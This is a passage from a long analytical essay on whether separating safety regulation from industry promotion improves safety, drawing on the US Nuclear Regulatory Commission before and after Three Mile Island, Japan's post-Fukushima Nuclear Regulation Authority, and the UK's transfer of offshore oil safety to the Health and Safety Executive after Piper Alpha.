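The injury rate, by contrast, fell from 1.82 to 1.74 per 200,000 hours, the lowest in ten years, while President Trump was pressing for more coal production, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026). If that pressure does weaken enforcement, inspection hours and citations per mine should fall before deaths rise. In fiscal 2025, inspectors spent 224 hours per coal mine and wrote about 40 citations per mine, almost unchanged from 225 and 41 the year before.

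## Nuclear power: the United States after 1975 and Japan after 2012

The United States separated nuclear safety regulation from promotion in January 1975, four years before its worst reactor accident, at Three Mile Island. Japan did so 18 months after the Fukushima accident. The American case is more useful for judging the effect of a split because no recent disaster had frightened the industry. If a split is enough to end lax regulation, American regulators should have become clearly stricter before the accident, but if it takes an accident, most of the change should have come after it.

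### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the jobs of making nuclear weapons, promoting civil nuclear power and protecting the public from it. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the safety job in 1975, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

The AEC's safety staff could order improvements to plants that were already running, which regulators call backfitting. Between 1962 and the mid-1970s they ordered 64 such improvements at one small Californian plant, Humboldt Bay, according to the NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of reactor safety.

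Promotion harmed safety research more visibly. By the late 1960s, the AEC's experts feared that if a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling failed, the core of a big new reactor could melt and breach its containment building. They had little experimental evidence that the emergency cooling would work. The AEC was building a test reactor to find out, but it diverted money from that project to the fast breeder reactor, a design that makes new fuel as it runs, according to a longer history by the NRC.

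In small experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the same break that had let out the coolant. The model core was only 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, so this didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. This is a strong example of promotion driving the budget of an agency that also regulated safety.

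The AEC had begun to change before Congress split it. In 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political and commercial battles. After hearings that produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, the AEC adopted cooling rules so strict that one utility closed an old plant instead of upgrading it. If regulation did get stricter after 1975, some of that change might have happened without the split.

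Congress had mixed reasons for splitting the AEC. Critics said that letting it regulate reactors was like letting a fox guard a henhouse. Nixon, by contrast, hoped after the Arab oil embargo that a new agency would license reactors faster. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012), a review of what the industry learned from its accidents, states that the United States divided the AEC "primarily for political and confidence reasons".

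### The separate regulator before Three Mile Island

The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unsolved safety problems. The main legal change was that the new commissioners made the final decisions on safety and had no duty to develop reactors. Congress gave the five commissioners staggered five-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and protected the safety research office by statute so that nobody could again spend its money on breeder reactors.

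The new agency put more effort into plants that were already running, which the AEC had neglected in favour of reviewing new designs. It quickly doubled the staff who worked on operating plants and gave them their own division. In 1977 it began to compare ten older reactors with then-current safety standards. It also expanded an AEC trial that stationed inspectors at plants full-time. Supporters of separation would predict these changes. No major accident had prompted them, although a serious fire in the control cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had added to the pressure.

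Other changes took much longer. The comparison of older reactors led to a long list of problems that the NRC closed out only in 1995. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the AEC commissioned in 1972 and the NRC published in 1975, calculated that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk of a serious accident than the sudden break of a large pipe. But the NRC's rules still focused on large pipe breaks, and its training requirements for plant operators remained weak.

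### What the Kemeny Commission found

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and coolant poured out. The operators misread their instruments and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, so very little radiation escaped.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an overview of its findings on the regulator, reported that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy survived among key officials below the top. The Kemeny Commission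 saw this in the NRC's reluctance to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences.

The investigators also found several warnings that the NRC had failed to act on:

- In 1975 its staff considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident, but opposition from the industry's trade association delayed the requirement. The operators at Three Mile Island could not see the full range of core temperatures in their control room.
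- In 1976 the independent experts on its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for more analysis of unlikely accidents before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. NRC staff labelled the question "generic", meaning that it concerned many plants, so they could license the reactor two years later without an answer.
- In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also interrupted their emergency cooling during an incident. The NRC's published account called the incident a valve malfunction and left out the operators' mistake. An inspector spent about five months trying to interest his superiors, then went directly to two commissioners, a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

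The delay to the instruments looks like deference to industry. The Davis-Besse case looks more like the result of a badly run bureaucracy, since investigators found that the NRC's main offices rarely shared information. Other failures came from engineers' assumptions. Companies had to analyse only accidents in which a single component failed, and inspectors concentrated on equipment and paid little attention to its operators. Another failure came from an effort to be impartial. The commissioners had barred themselves from discussing licensing cases with some of their senior staff, which cut them off from the agency they were supposed to lead.

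The NRC also seldom punished companies. Congress's auditors had reported early in 1979 that the agency took too long to impose fines and sometimes reduced them to spare companies financial hardship. But Congress had also set a low cap on fines. After the accident, the NRC proposed to fine the plant's operator \$155,000, the most the law allowed, according to Time's *Energy*. Congress raised the cap twentyfold in 1980.

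The Kemeny Commission's findings show that four years of structural separation did not end lax regulation, but they are weaker evidence that the split achieved nothing. Investigators look hardest for faults after an accident, and nobody had examined the AEC in the same way in 1974, so the NRC might have been better than its predecessor and still bad. The Commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, who would work within the executive branch. It was therefore willing to give up some formal independence from the president in return for better management and new staff. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

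### Unplanned outages before and after the accident

The best study of what followed is *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), which examines unplanned outages, in which a malfunction or mistake forces a plant to shut down. More than 70% of these began with a scram, in which the control rods drop rapidly into the core to stop the reaction. A scram puts great stress on the equipment, so each one could turn a minor fault into a serious accident.

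Simply counting outages per year would have been misleading. Plants spent more time shut down after 1979, and a plant that isn't running can't have an unplanned outage. A reactor is also more likely to fail in its first days after a restart. So the researchers collected 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and estimated the risk that a plant would have an unplanned outage at any given moment, if it had run without one until then. They wrote this risk as

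$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\alpha + x\beta}$$

where $t$ is the time since the plant started up, $h_0(t)$ is how the risk normally changes during a run, and $\alpha$ is the plant's own level of risk in a given period. The term $x\beta$ adjusts for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the last outage and whether the plant was in its first year. They could then compare $\alpha$ for the same plant before and after the accident.

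| Period | What had changed | Average run between outages | Risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | Separate regulator since January 1975 | 26 days | 1.00 |
| 1980–85 | Reforms after Three Mile Island begin | 33 days | 0.80 |
| 1986–91 | Most reforms in place; NRC keeps some plants shut for years | 53 days | 0.51 |

The risk had roughly halved by the last period, with a narrow range of statistical error (0.46 to 0.56). David and colleagues doubted that operators' growing experience explained the drop, because plants usually improve most in their first decade and these improved fastest as they entered their second. The improvement was also greatest where regulators had probably pushed hardest. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest risk.

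That last pattern could partly be a return to the average after a bad run. The researchers thought this implausible because the plants with unusually good records didn't get worse. It also wouldn't explain why the average risk for all 47 plants halved.

The study can't show whether outages were more common under the AEC, because its "before" period starts a year after the NRC opened. It therefore can't measure the effect of the split. It does show that much of the risk in the NRC's first years was avoidable, since the same plants later halved it under the same agency. The fall after 1985 could be a slow effect of the split, as the AEC's old staff retired, but its timing fits equally well with reforms that began after the accident and took years to complete.

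Unplanned outages are also an imperfect measure of danger. Before the accident, the first reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, yet it had the same flaw in a cooling system valve as the neighboring reactor that melted.

Later figures show the same downward trend. The NRC reported in its 2009 *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* that automatic shutdowns of running reactors fell from over 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007, although more plants were operating. Significant events, such as a shutdown with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1. The agency was describing its own success, and the figures begin ten years after the split, but the fall is too large to be due to chance.

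The NRC was lenient in at least one case despite a good average. In 2002, 27 years after safety regulation was separated from promotion, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's staff had considered ordering the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then allowed it to run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

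### The industry's own institute and the sale of reactors

After 1979 the NRC, among other reforms, made resident inspectors permanent at every site, tightened the training and licensing of operators, and opened an office to look for patterns in reports from plants. But the utilities were also frightened, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its members' plants, accredits their training and shares information about equipment failures. Every utility that owned a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, and by 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees.

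INPO's members spent heavily on training. The industry had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and its training staff grew eightfold while the number of reactors rose by two-thirds. INPO and the NRC were both trying to reduce scrams at the same plants in the same years, so their effects can't be separated in the outage study. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear regulation with financial regulation, single out INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives as a reason for the industry's success in managing risk.

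INPO complicates the case for separation because it belongs to the industry it inspects. Blandford and May partly credit its success to privacy, since it shares lessons about operations but keeps each plant's rating confidential. They still consider an independent, competent and well-funded regulator necessary for safety, though not sufficient. INPO may also have worked better because utilities knew the NRC could shut their plants if INPO failed.

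Another rival explanation is electricity market reform. Around 2001, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that earned money only when they sold power. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that had not changed hands. She found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Her measures included fires, emergency shutdowns and serious enforcement actions, and she noted that the estimates were noisy because such events were rare.

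Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of this kind of research. Their estimate of the effect of a sale on emergency shutdowns was much smaller, and the effect disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. Market reform is therefore a doubtful cause of the later improvement, and it came too late to explain why outage risk had halved by 1991. The finding matters for the debate about promotion because it gives no support to the fear that owners who depend on output will run their plants less safely.

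### Did the new regulator refuse too much?

American reactor orders collapsed just as the NRC opened, which seems to support Devanney's complaint about regulators with no stake in output. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

The NRC probably did not cause the initial collapse, since it had hardly begun work. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil embargo, and rising interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance. The NRC could have contributed to later cancellations, because its new requirements after 1979 added years and large costs to plants under construction.

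*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American licensing, offers some evidence that those delays made reactors safer. Reactors that had waited longer for an operating licence went on to report fewer safety events, and this held up in many versions of the analysis. Regulators probably spend longest on the worst applications, which would tend to produce the opposite pattern. But reportable events are mostly minor, so even a clear fall in them is weak evidence of how many lives a year's delay saves, and it doesn't account for the deaths from burning coal in the meantime.

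The same study found that reviews took about 9% longer where state governments were substantially more involved. Some of the delay that critics blame on the federal regulator therefore seems to have come from state involvement.

### Japan's regulator inside the economy ministry

Japan kept promotion and safety regulation together much longer. In 2001 it created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and attached it to the ministry's energy agency, which promoted nuclear power. A small commission in the cabinet office reviewed its work but could only advise. Officials also moved between regulatory and promotional posts every few years, as Japanese civil servants commonly do. Inspectors might therefore next work for the people whose projects they had just judged, and they rarely stayed long enough to become experts.

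On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Blandford and May write that people had anticipated such a tsunami but disregarded the possibility, and that poor siting, design and emergency response made the accident much worse.

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, but the regulators had not made the company act. The regulators had also learned of measures the NRC required after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to prepare plants for a sudden loss of equipment, but had not passed them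 on to Japanese companies.

The NRC, a separate regulator, imposed its requirement, while a combined regulator did not act. But the NRC was responding to a terrorist attack on the United States, and the attack may explain the difference better than the separation of promotion from regulation does.

The parliamentary commission saw the regulator's place in the ministry as only part of the problem. It called the regulators' independence a mockery, but it also thought that companies could capture them because they lacked expertise. It warned that renaming institutions or replacing their staff would not be enough. The Kemeny Commission's criticisms were similar, although the agency it criticised was already separate.

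### How the 2012 authority differs

A year after the accident, the ruling and opposition parties had still not agreed on what should replace the old regulator, as Blandford and May noted at the time. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012. It has five commissioners, whom parliament approves for five-year terms. It is attached to the environment ministry for administrative purposes, but the minister can't tell the commissioners how to rule on a reactor.

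Most of the first staff of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority came from the old regulators, as the NRC's had in 1975. To reduce the influence of their former careers, the law said that officials should not return to the ministries that promote nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions in the first five years. In 2014 the authority absorbed a separate organisation of technical specialists, which gave it more expertise of its own.

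The same law required companies to bring existing reactors up to new standards, something the old regulator had lacked the legal power to demand. The standards, which took effect in July 2013, required better protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, more backup power, and vents that filter radioactive gas. The law also limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one extension of up to 20. Because the split in Japan came with stricter rules and a frightened public, it is nearly impossible to separate its effects from theirs.

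The authority's decisions show that its behaviour changed, whatever the cause:

- No Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015, when the first one restarted under the new standards. Companies had 54 reactors before the accident, and by early 2026 only 15 had restarted. Companies closed about 20 for good, often because the upgrades would have cost too much.
- In 2019 it refused to give companies more time to build backup control centres that would keep working after a terrorist attack. Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor at Sendai in 2020 because it had missed the deadline.
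- In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running the huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after failures in its security, and kept the ban in place until the end of 2023.
- In November 2024 it rejected the second reactor at Tsuruga, its first outright refusal under the new standards, because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath the building.

The authority caused only part of the lost output. Courts stopped several reactors that it had approved, and some governors were slow to consent to restarts. *The Economist* approved of a regulator that made reopening harder than ministers wanted, but some of the difficulty came from judges and local politicians.

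In *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority*, the political scientist Florentine Koppenborg asked how the agency resisted pressure from supporters of nuclear power when most nuclear safety agencies are less independent than regulators in other industries. Using documents and interviews in Japanese and English, she concluded that the agency's own experts freed it from relying on nuclear companies, and that it also separated itself from the rest of the bureaucracy. Researchers usually measure a regulator's independence from politicians and industry, but in Japan career officials in other ministries may be just as powerful.

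Koppenborg's explanation matches what the parliamentary commission thought had gone wrong, and it suggests that moving inspectors out of a ministry does little good unless they also have their own expertise and careers. However, the explanation rests on one agency, and public hostility to nuclear power after 2011 may have protected the authority just as much, because ministers had little to gain from overruling it when most voters distrusted reactors. Her study also explains the authority's independence but not whether that independence made reactors safer.

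### Why Japan's accident record can't settle the matter

Most of Japan's reactors have stayed shut since the reform, and those that did restart have run for too short a time to show much. If each of the 15 had run without a break since it restarted, they would have about 100 reactor-years between them, and their real total is lower. Before 2011 Japan's reactors had accumulated about 1,500 reactor-years and had one major accident. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of no major accident in the next 100 reactor-years would be

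$$e^{-100/1500} \approx 94\%$$

If the new authority had halved the risk, the chance of a clean record since 2015 would be 97%. So that record is almost equally likely whether or not the reform worked.

Precursor events, such as automatic shutdowns, would normally help, but there are too few of these as well. At the American rate in 2007, about one automatic shutdown a year for every two plants, ten running reactors would have about five a year, and chance alone would often change that to three or seven. Companies also restarted the reactors they thought most likely to pass the new standards, so the plants now running probably differ from those that ran before 2011. Comparing the two periods would fairly credit the authority for closing weak plants, but it would also credit the authority for plants that were already safe.

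Japan therefore offers better evidence about the regulator's behaviour than about safety. The regulator's first refusal, its willingness to enforce deadlines and its long reviews are what advocates of separation predicted. Critics can use the same facts as evidence that useful plants stayed shut while Japan burned more imported coal and gas in their place.

### Promotional goals return

In both countries, politicians have recently changed the regulator's work in favour of building and running more reactors, without merging it with a promotional agency. In Japan, they moved the decision on how long reactors may run away from the regulator. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices, the government wanted to let reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting time spent shut for safety reviews or court orders. Officials from the safety authority and the economy ministry met privately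 several times about the change in 2022, before the authority's commissioners had discussed it.

The commissioners approved the change in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified it and that it would not improve safety. Under the old regulator, an objection like his might never have become public. Since June 2025 the economy minister has decided how long a reactor may operate, and the authority checks the condition of reactors at least every ten years once they have run for thirty years. The authority can still stop an unsafe reactor, but the limit on a reactor's life is no longer in its own law.

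In February 2025 Japan's cabinet adopted an energy plan that dropped the earlier aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2026. That month Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly when it applied to restart its Hamaoka plant, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority halted its review. The halt suggests the authority will still hold up a restart when it has clear grounds.

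American politicians have gone further. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. This is milder than a duty to promote, and it partly addresses the complaint that a safety regulator ignores the cost of delay. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as telling the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, four years before his term ended, despite the staggered terms that Congress designed in 1974.

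The NRC proposed its overhaul of reactor rules in September 2026 and finalised the first major change in October. Companies that have tested a reactor under the Department of Energy or the Department of War can now use the results to support an application for a commercial licence. They must still identify how the commercial plant differs from the tested reactor and show that the plant meets the NRC's requirements, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

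The Department of Energy descends from the promotional half of the old AEC, so this rule lets evidence cross the boundary that Congress drew in 1975. That need not be harmful, since a test result is useful whoever produced it, and defenders of combined regulators have long complained that splits keep regulators from such data. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, fear that the NRC will rely on the departments' judgement. Some pointed out that outsiders might be unable to check classified data. The NRC replied that it will still review every application independently. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported that guidance for these faster reviews took effect on 23 November.

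Whether the NRC can keep that promise depends on its staff. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Shorter deadlines leave the remaining reviewers less time to run their own calculations instead of relying on the applicant's.

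The NRC has also reduced opportunities for others to object. In November 2026 it finalised rules, including strict deadlines, for hearings in which the public contests a licence. It dropped two of its more restrictive proposals, including limits on non-lawyers who represent themselves or others, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

Later that month the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee will concentrate on novel or noteworthy safety issues. It will lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its power to recommend a new rule and receive a reply within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would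 focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most", in an announcement carried by Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). But in 1976, before the Three Mile Island accident, the committee was asking for a closer look at accidents that NRC staff thought too unlikely to hold up a licence, and such a request might not have seemed novel or noteworthy then.

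If these changes weaken regulation, the first signs should be fewer refusals and fewer serious enforcement actions, followed by more precursor events. American reactors run enough hours for us to detect an increase in precursor events. They have about 50 automatic shutdowns a year, and chance typically moves that count by about seven, so a rise to 75 would stand out. The cause would be much harder to identify, because the new mission, the new rules and the loss of experienced staff all came within about two years of each other.

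## The UK offshore industry after 1991

In April 1991 Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted North Sea oil, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Until then the department had both licensed oil companies and inspected their platforms. HSE already regulated safety at most workplaces on land, had no duty to promote oil, and answered to the employment secretary. In November 1992 the government made regulations requiring a safety case for every offshore installation.

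The 19 months between the two changes aren't enough to show whether the move alone made platforms safer. Oil companies didn't wait for the rules. In March 1991, a month before the move, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament he would be surprised if any operator had not already begun work on its safety cases, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of debates. The leak data listed in HSE's *Offshore statistics* begin in 1992, so nobody can use them to compare leaks before and after the move.

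The history of the decision is more informative than the accident figures, because an earlier government considered and rejected the same move in 1980.

### The move that ministers rejected in 1980

In 1980 three agencies shared responsibility for offshore safety, and their rules overlapped and sometimes conflicted. A committee under J. H. Burgoyne, an expert on industrial safety, agreed that one agency should lead but disagreed about which. The majority wanted the petroleum engineering division of the Department of Energy. Two trade union officials, R. Lyons and J. Miller, wanted HSE. They thought a ministry that sponsored an industry could have a conflict of interest if it also policed its safety.

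Ministers sided with the majority. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1980), the energy minister Hamish Gray argued that platforms were unlike anything on land, since crews lived on top of tightly packed equipment at very high pressure. He said that only his department had inspectors who understood platforms, and that they often needed information about the oil reservoir from the department's geologists and engineers. Those experts were scarce, and the department also needed them to advise on developing oilfields.

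Gray, a minister who ran a combined regulator, defended the arrangement with the coordination argument. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell objected that the same experts could advise a separate agency. Gray answered that it would be a great mistake to consider safety and the reservoir in isolation, but he didn't explain why a separate agency couldn't ask for the information.

The government did give outsiders a role under an arrangement that began in February 1981. Four HSE inspectors joined the department, which enforced the main workplace safety law offshore as HSE's agent. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, advised the energy secretary on new offshore rules. Because the commission could only advise and the energy secretary decided, this was close to what Biber calls "agency as lobbyist". The arrangement had been in place for seven years when the Piper Alpha disaster happened.

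### What Lord Cullen found

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform tried to restart a pump without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve from its pipework for maintenance. Condensate, a light liquid fuel, leaked and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping gas towards the fire. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 men on board and two rescuers.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, mainly blamed Occidental, which operated Piper Alpha, but he also harshly criticised the Department of Energy. Its inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988. Hansard's *Piper Alpha Platform* records that the second visit ended eight days before the explosion. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Vielvoye, 1990, Oil & Gas Journal). They had missed several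 obvious defects. He also doubted that even careful inspections of this kind could show whether a company was managing safety well.

This counts against the case Gray had made in 1980. If inspectors worked better alongside reservoir engineers, they should at least have noticed obvious faults on the platform. The inquiry heard, for example, that scale had long been blocking many of the nozzles meant to spray water on a fire, which inspectors could have found without any knowledge of geology.

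Cullen attributed much of the trouble to a persistent shortage of staff and to poor training and leadership. Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, said in one debate that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations when Piper Alpha exploded, and in another that it had six. Nine of the 46 jobs in the department's safety section were vacant, and it investigated only 40% of fatal and serious accidents.

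Wakeham gave a more favourable account in Hansard (1990). He said the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60, and that the department had raised their pay by 23% because it was competing for their skills. The figure of 60 probably includes specialists as well as field inspectors, and it dates from two years after the disaster. Still, his account suggests that extra money began to arrive before HSE took over, as people who credit money rather than separation would expect.

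Dobson thought the shortage resulted from combining the two jobs. He said the department had spent more on publicity than on its offshore inspectors. When MPs asked energy secretaries in 1983, 1984 and 1985 to list the department's main achievements, the answers totalled 2,405 words and did not include the word "safety". An opposition politician picked these examples, but they fit the prediction that officials and ministers in a combined regulator are praised for output. But oil companies could outbid any government agency for engineers, so a separate regulator would also have struggled to recruit them.

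### Why he chose the Health and Safety Executive

Cullen recommended a single offshore regulator and concluded "on balance" that it should be part of HSE. Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had not made this recommendation on grounds of independence, and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham was defending his own department, but he published the report the same day, so MPs could easily have checked his account against it.

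Cullen's complaint was more that the department had fallen behind. In 1980 Burgoyne's committee had recommended rules that set goals for companies instead of prescribing equipment, and the government had accepted almost all its proposals. Cullen found virtually no progress towards such rules since. He concluded that the department's policy had set back offshore safety regulation by many years and cut it off from modern onshore practice. HSE regulated large onshore plants, where companies already used something like safety cases.

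The transfer separated safety from promotion, but it also merged offshore safety regulation with onshore safety regulation. Barrell (1992), written by the first head of HSE's offshore division, describes how the new body took over functions from both the Department of Energy and the Department of Transport. If the transfer made platforms safer, the reason might be that inspectors joined experienced colleagues, rather than that they left a ministry that promoted oil production.

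Advocates of separation can reply that the department's motives might explain why it accepted a recommendation and then did almost nothing about it for eight years. A department that wanted quick production had little reason to write demanding new rules, even if no official consciously chose oil over safety. The American offshore regulator's unfinished rule on safety management systems, which it proposed in 2006, could have the same explanation. But there is no direct evidence of the motive in either country, and neglect by an understaffed office would look the same.

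The oil companies hoped for a prompt and effective transfer, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990). This doesn't suggest that they had captured the department, since companies that had captured their regulator would normally try to keep it. They may also have thought the transfer inevitable, or expected to do well under rules that set goals and let them decide how to meet them.

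### What the safety case rules did

The regulations took effect at the end of May 1993, and from December 1995 it was illegal to run an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. In it, the company had to identify what could cause a major accident, show that it had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, and show that its system for managing safety worked. Each installation also needed a refuge to protect the crew while they waited for evacuation, because most of those who died on Piper Alpha had stayed in living quarters that filled with smoke.

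HSE's assessors sent companies written notes about problems. If a note was of the most serious kind, HSE would not accept the company's safety case until the problem was resolved. If it was of the next most serious kind, HSE might not accept it. By March 1995, HSE had sent 13 notes of the most serious kind and 575 of the next. In a sample of the notes, about 45% concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and 15% management. Some led to new equipment or better fire protection for escape routes.

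These figures come from HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the main official assessment of the new rules. HSE was judging its own work, but it commissioned Aberdeen University to survey managers and workers, partly so that they would speak frankly. The university's researchers estimated that the industry spent or committed £2.3–2.6 billion between 1988 and 1995 in response to Piper Alpha and Cullen's report. Safety cases accounted for about half of this, £1.2–1.4 billion, and the rest went on measures such as emergency shutdown valves on pipelines.

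The Department of Energy had required the valves in 1989, while it was still responsible for both promoting the industry and regulating its safety. They stop the gas in a pipeline from feeding a fire on a platform, as it did on Piper Alpha. The department had also introduced elected safety representatives on platforms that year. A combined regulator alarmed by a disaster could evidently write useful rules quickly, at least when the lesson was obvious.

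Managers disagreed about what had changed their companies. Of the 21 companies surveyed, nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Some managers thought the shock of the disaster mattered most. Most considered new attitudes and procedures more important than the engineering work that followed the disaster. The researchers tried to separate the effects of the rules from those of the disaster and the report, which was difficult, but they did not try to separate them from the effects of the change of regulator.

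Workers were mostly positive. The university collected 1,102 questionnaires from people flying out to installations, and 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. More than 80% thought managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988. That comparison relies on workers' memories over a long period, which includes three years before the move to HSE.

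HSE also used the companies' own calculations to estimate how much risk had fallen. On 13 installations with enough data, the calculations implied an average of 4 deaths a year before the improvements in the safety cases and 1.19 afterwards, a drop of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the drop. HSE warned that other causes had probably contributed, including business decisions and other laws.

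A bigger weakness is that the estimate didn't count any accidents. Companies that wanted HSE to accept their safety cases calculated the benefit of work that some of them had not yet done. The calculated risk is also hard to reconcile with what happened later. At 1.19 deaths a year, those 13 installations alone would have about 12 deaths in a decade, but the whole British offshore industry had eight in the ten years to 2014/15. The death record can't confirm the calculation, but it doesn't prove it wrong either, since a long-run average includes disasters that may not happen in any given decade.

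There is little sign that HSE's inspectors suffered from losing their geologist colleagues, which had been the government's main worry in 1980. The evaluation mentions no complaint that the new regulator lacked information about reservoirs. Managers complained about paperwork, the number of new rules and the heavy use of risk calculations, which some distrusted. Drilling companies complained that a law written after a fire on a large production platform didn't suit them.

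### Accidents before and after the move

The table compares figures from before the move with more recent ones. Most of the earlier figures come from Dobson's speech in the March 1991 debate. The 2021 figures come from HSE, and its injury rates imply that about 21,700 people worked offshore that year. The number of deaths in the decade to 2014/15 comes from the trade magazine Oil & Gas Advancement, which was reporting HSE's statistics.

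| Measure | Before the move | After the move | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 167 in the Piper Alpha disaster alone | 8 in the ten years to 2014/15; 4 in the ten years to 2021 | Later figures leave out helicopter crashes |
| Serious injuries per 100,000 workers | 290 in 1988; 280 in 1989 | 74 in 2021 | Narrower legal definition since October 2013 |
| Dangerous occurrences per 1,000 workers | 7.7 in 1988; 10.2 in 1989 | 9.1 in 2021 | Different reporting rules since 1996 |
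| Enforcement notices | 13 orders to stop work in about 12 years | 28 orders to make improvements in 2021 | The department kept no record of stop-work orders under an older law |
| Prosecutions | 7 after accidents in 1987–89, none after routine inspections | 1 conviction in 2021 | Not every prosecution ends in a conviction |
| Oil and gas releases | No comparable series | 91 in 2021 | HSE's data begin in 1992 |

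The enforcement figures suggest that HSE acts more often than the department did. But an improvement notice only gives a company a deadline to fix a problem. The 13 earlier notices stopped dangerous work, and HSE issued none of that kind in 2021. Prosecutions are better evidence. In three years the department brought none after a routine inspection, which fits Cullen's view that its inspectors weren't finding much.

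Serious injuries per worker fell by about 74% between 1989 and 2021, or roughly 4% a year. Deaths per miner fell about as fast in American metal and non-metal mines between 1977 and 2000, under the same regulator throughout. Some of the British fall must come from the narrower definition of a serious injury. Without yearly figures using a single definition, we can't tell whether the improvement sped up when HSE took over, when the safety case rules came in, or at all.

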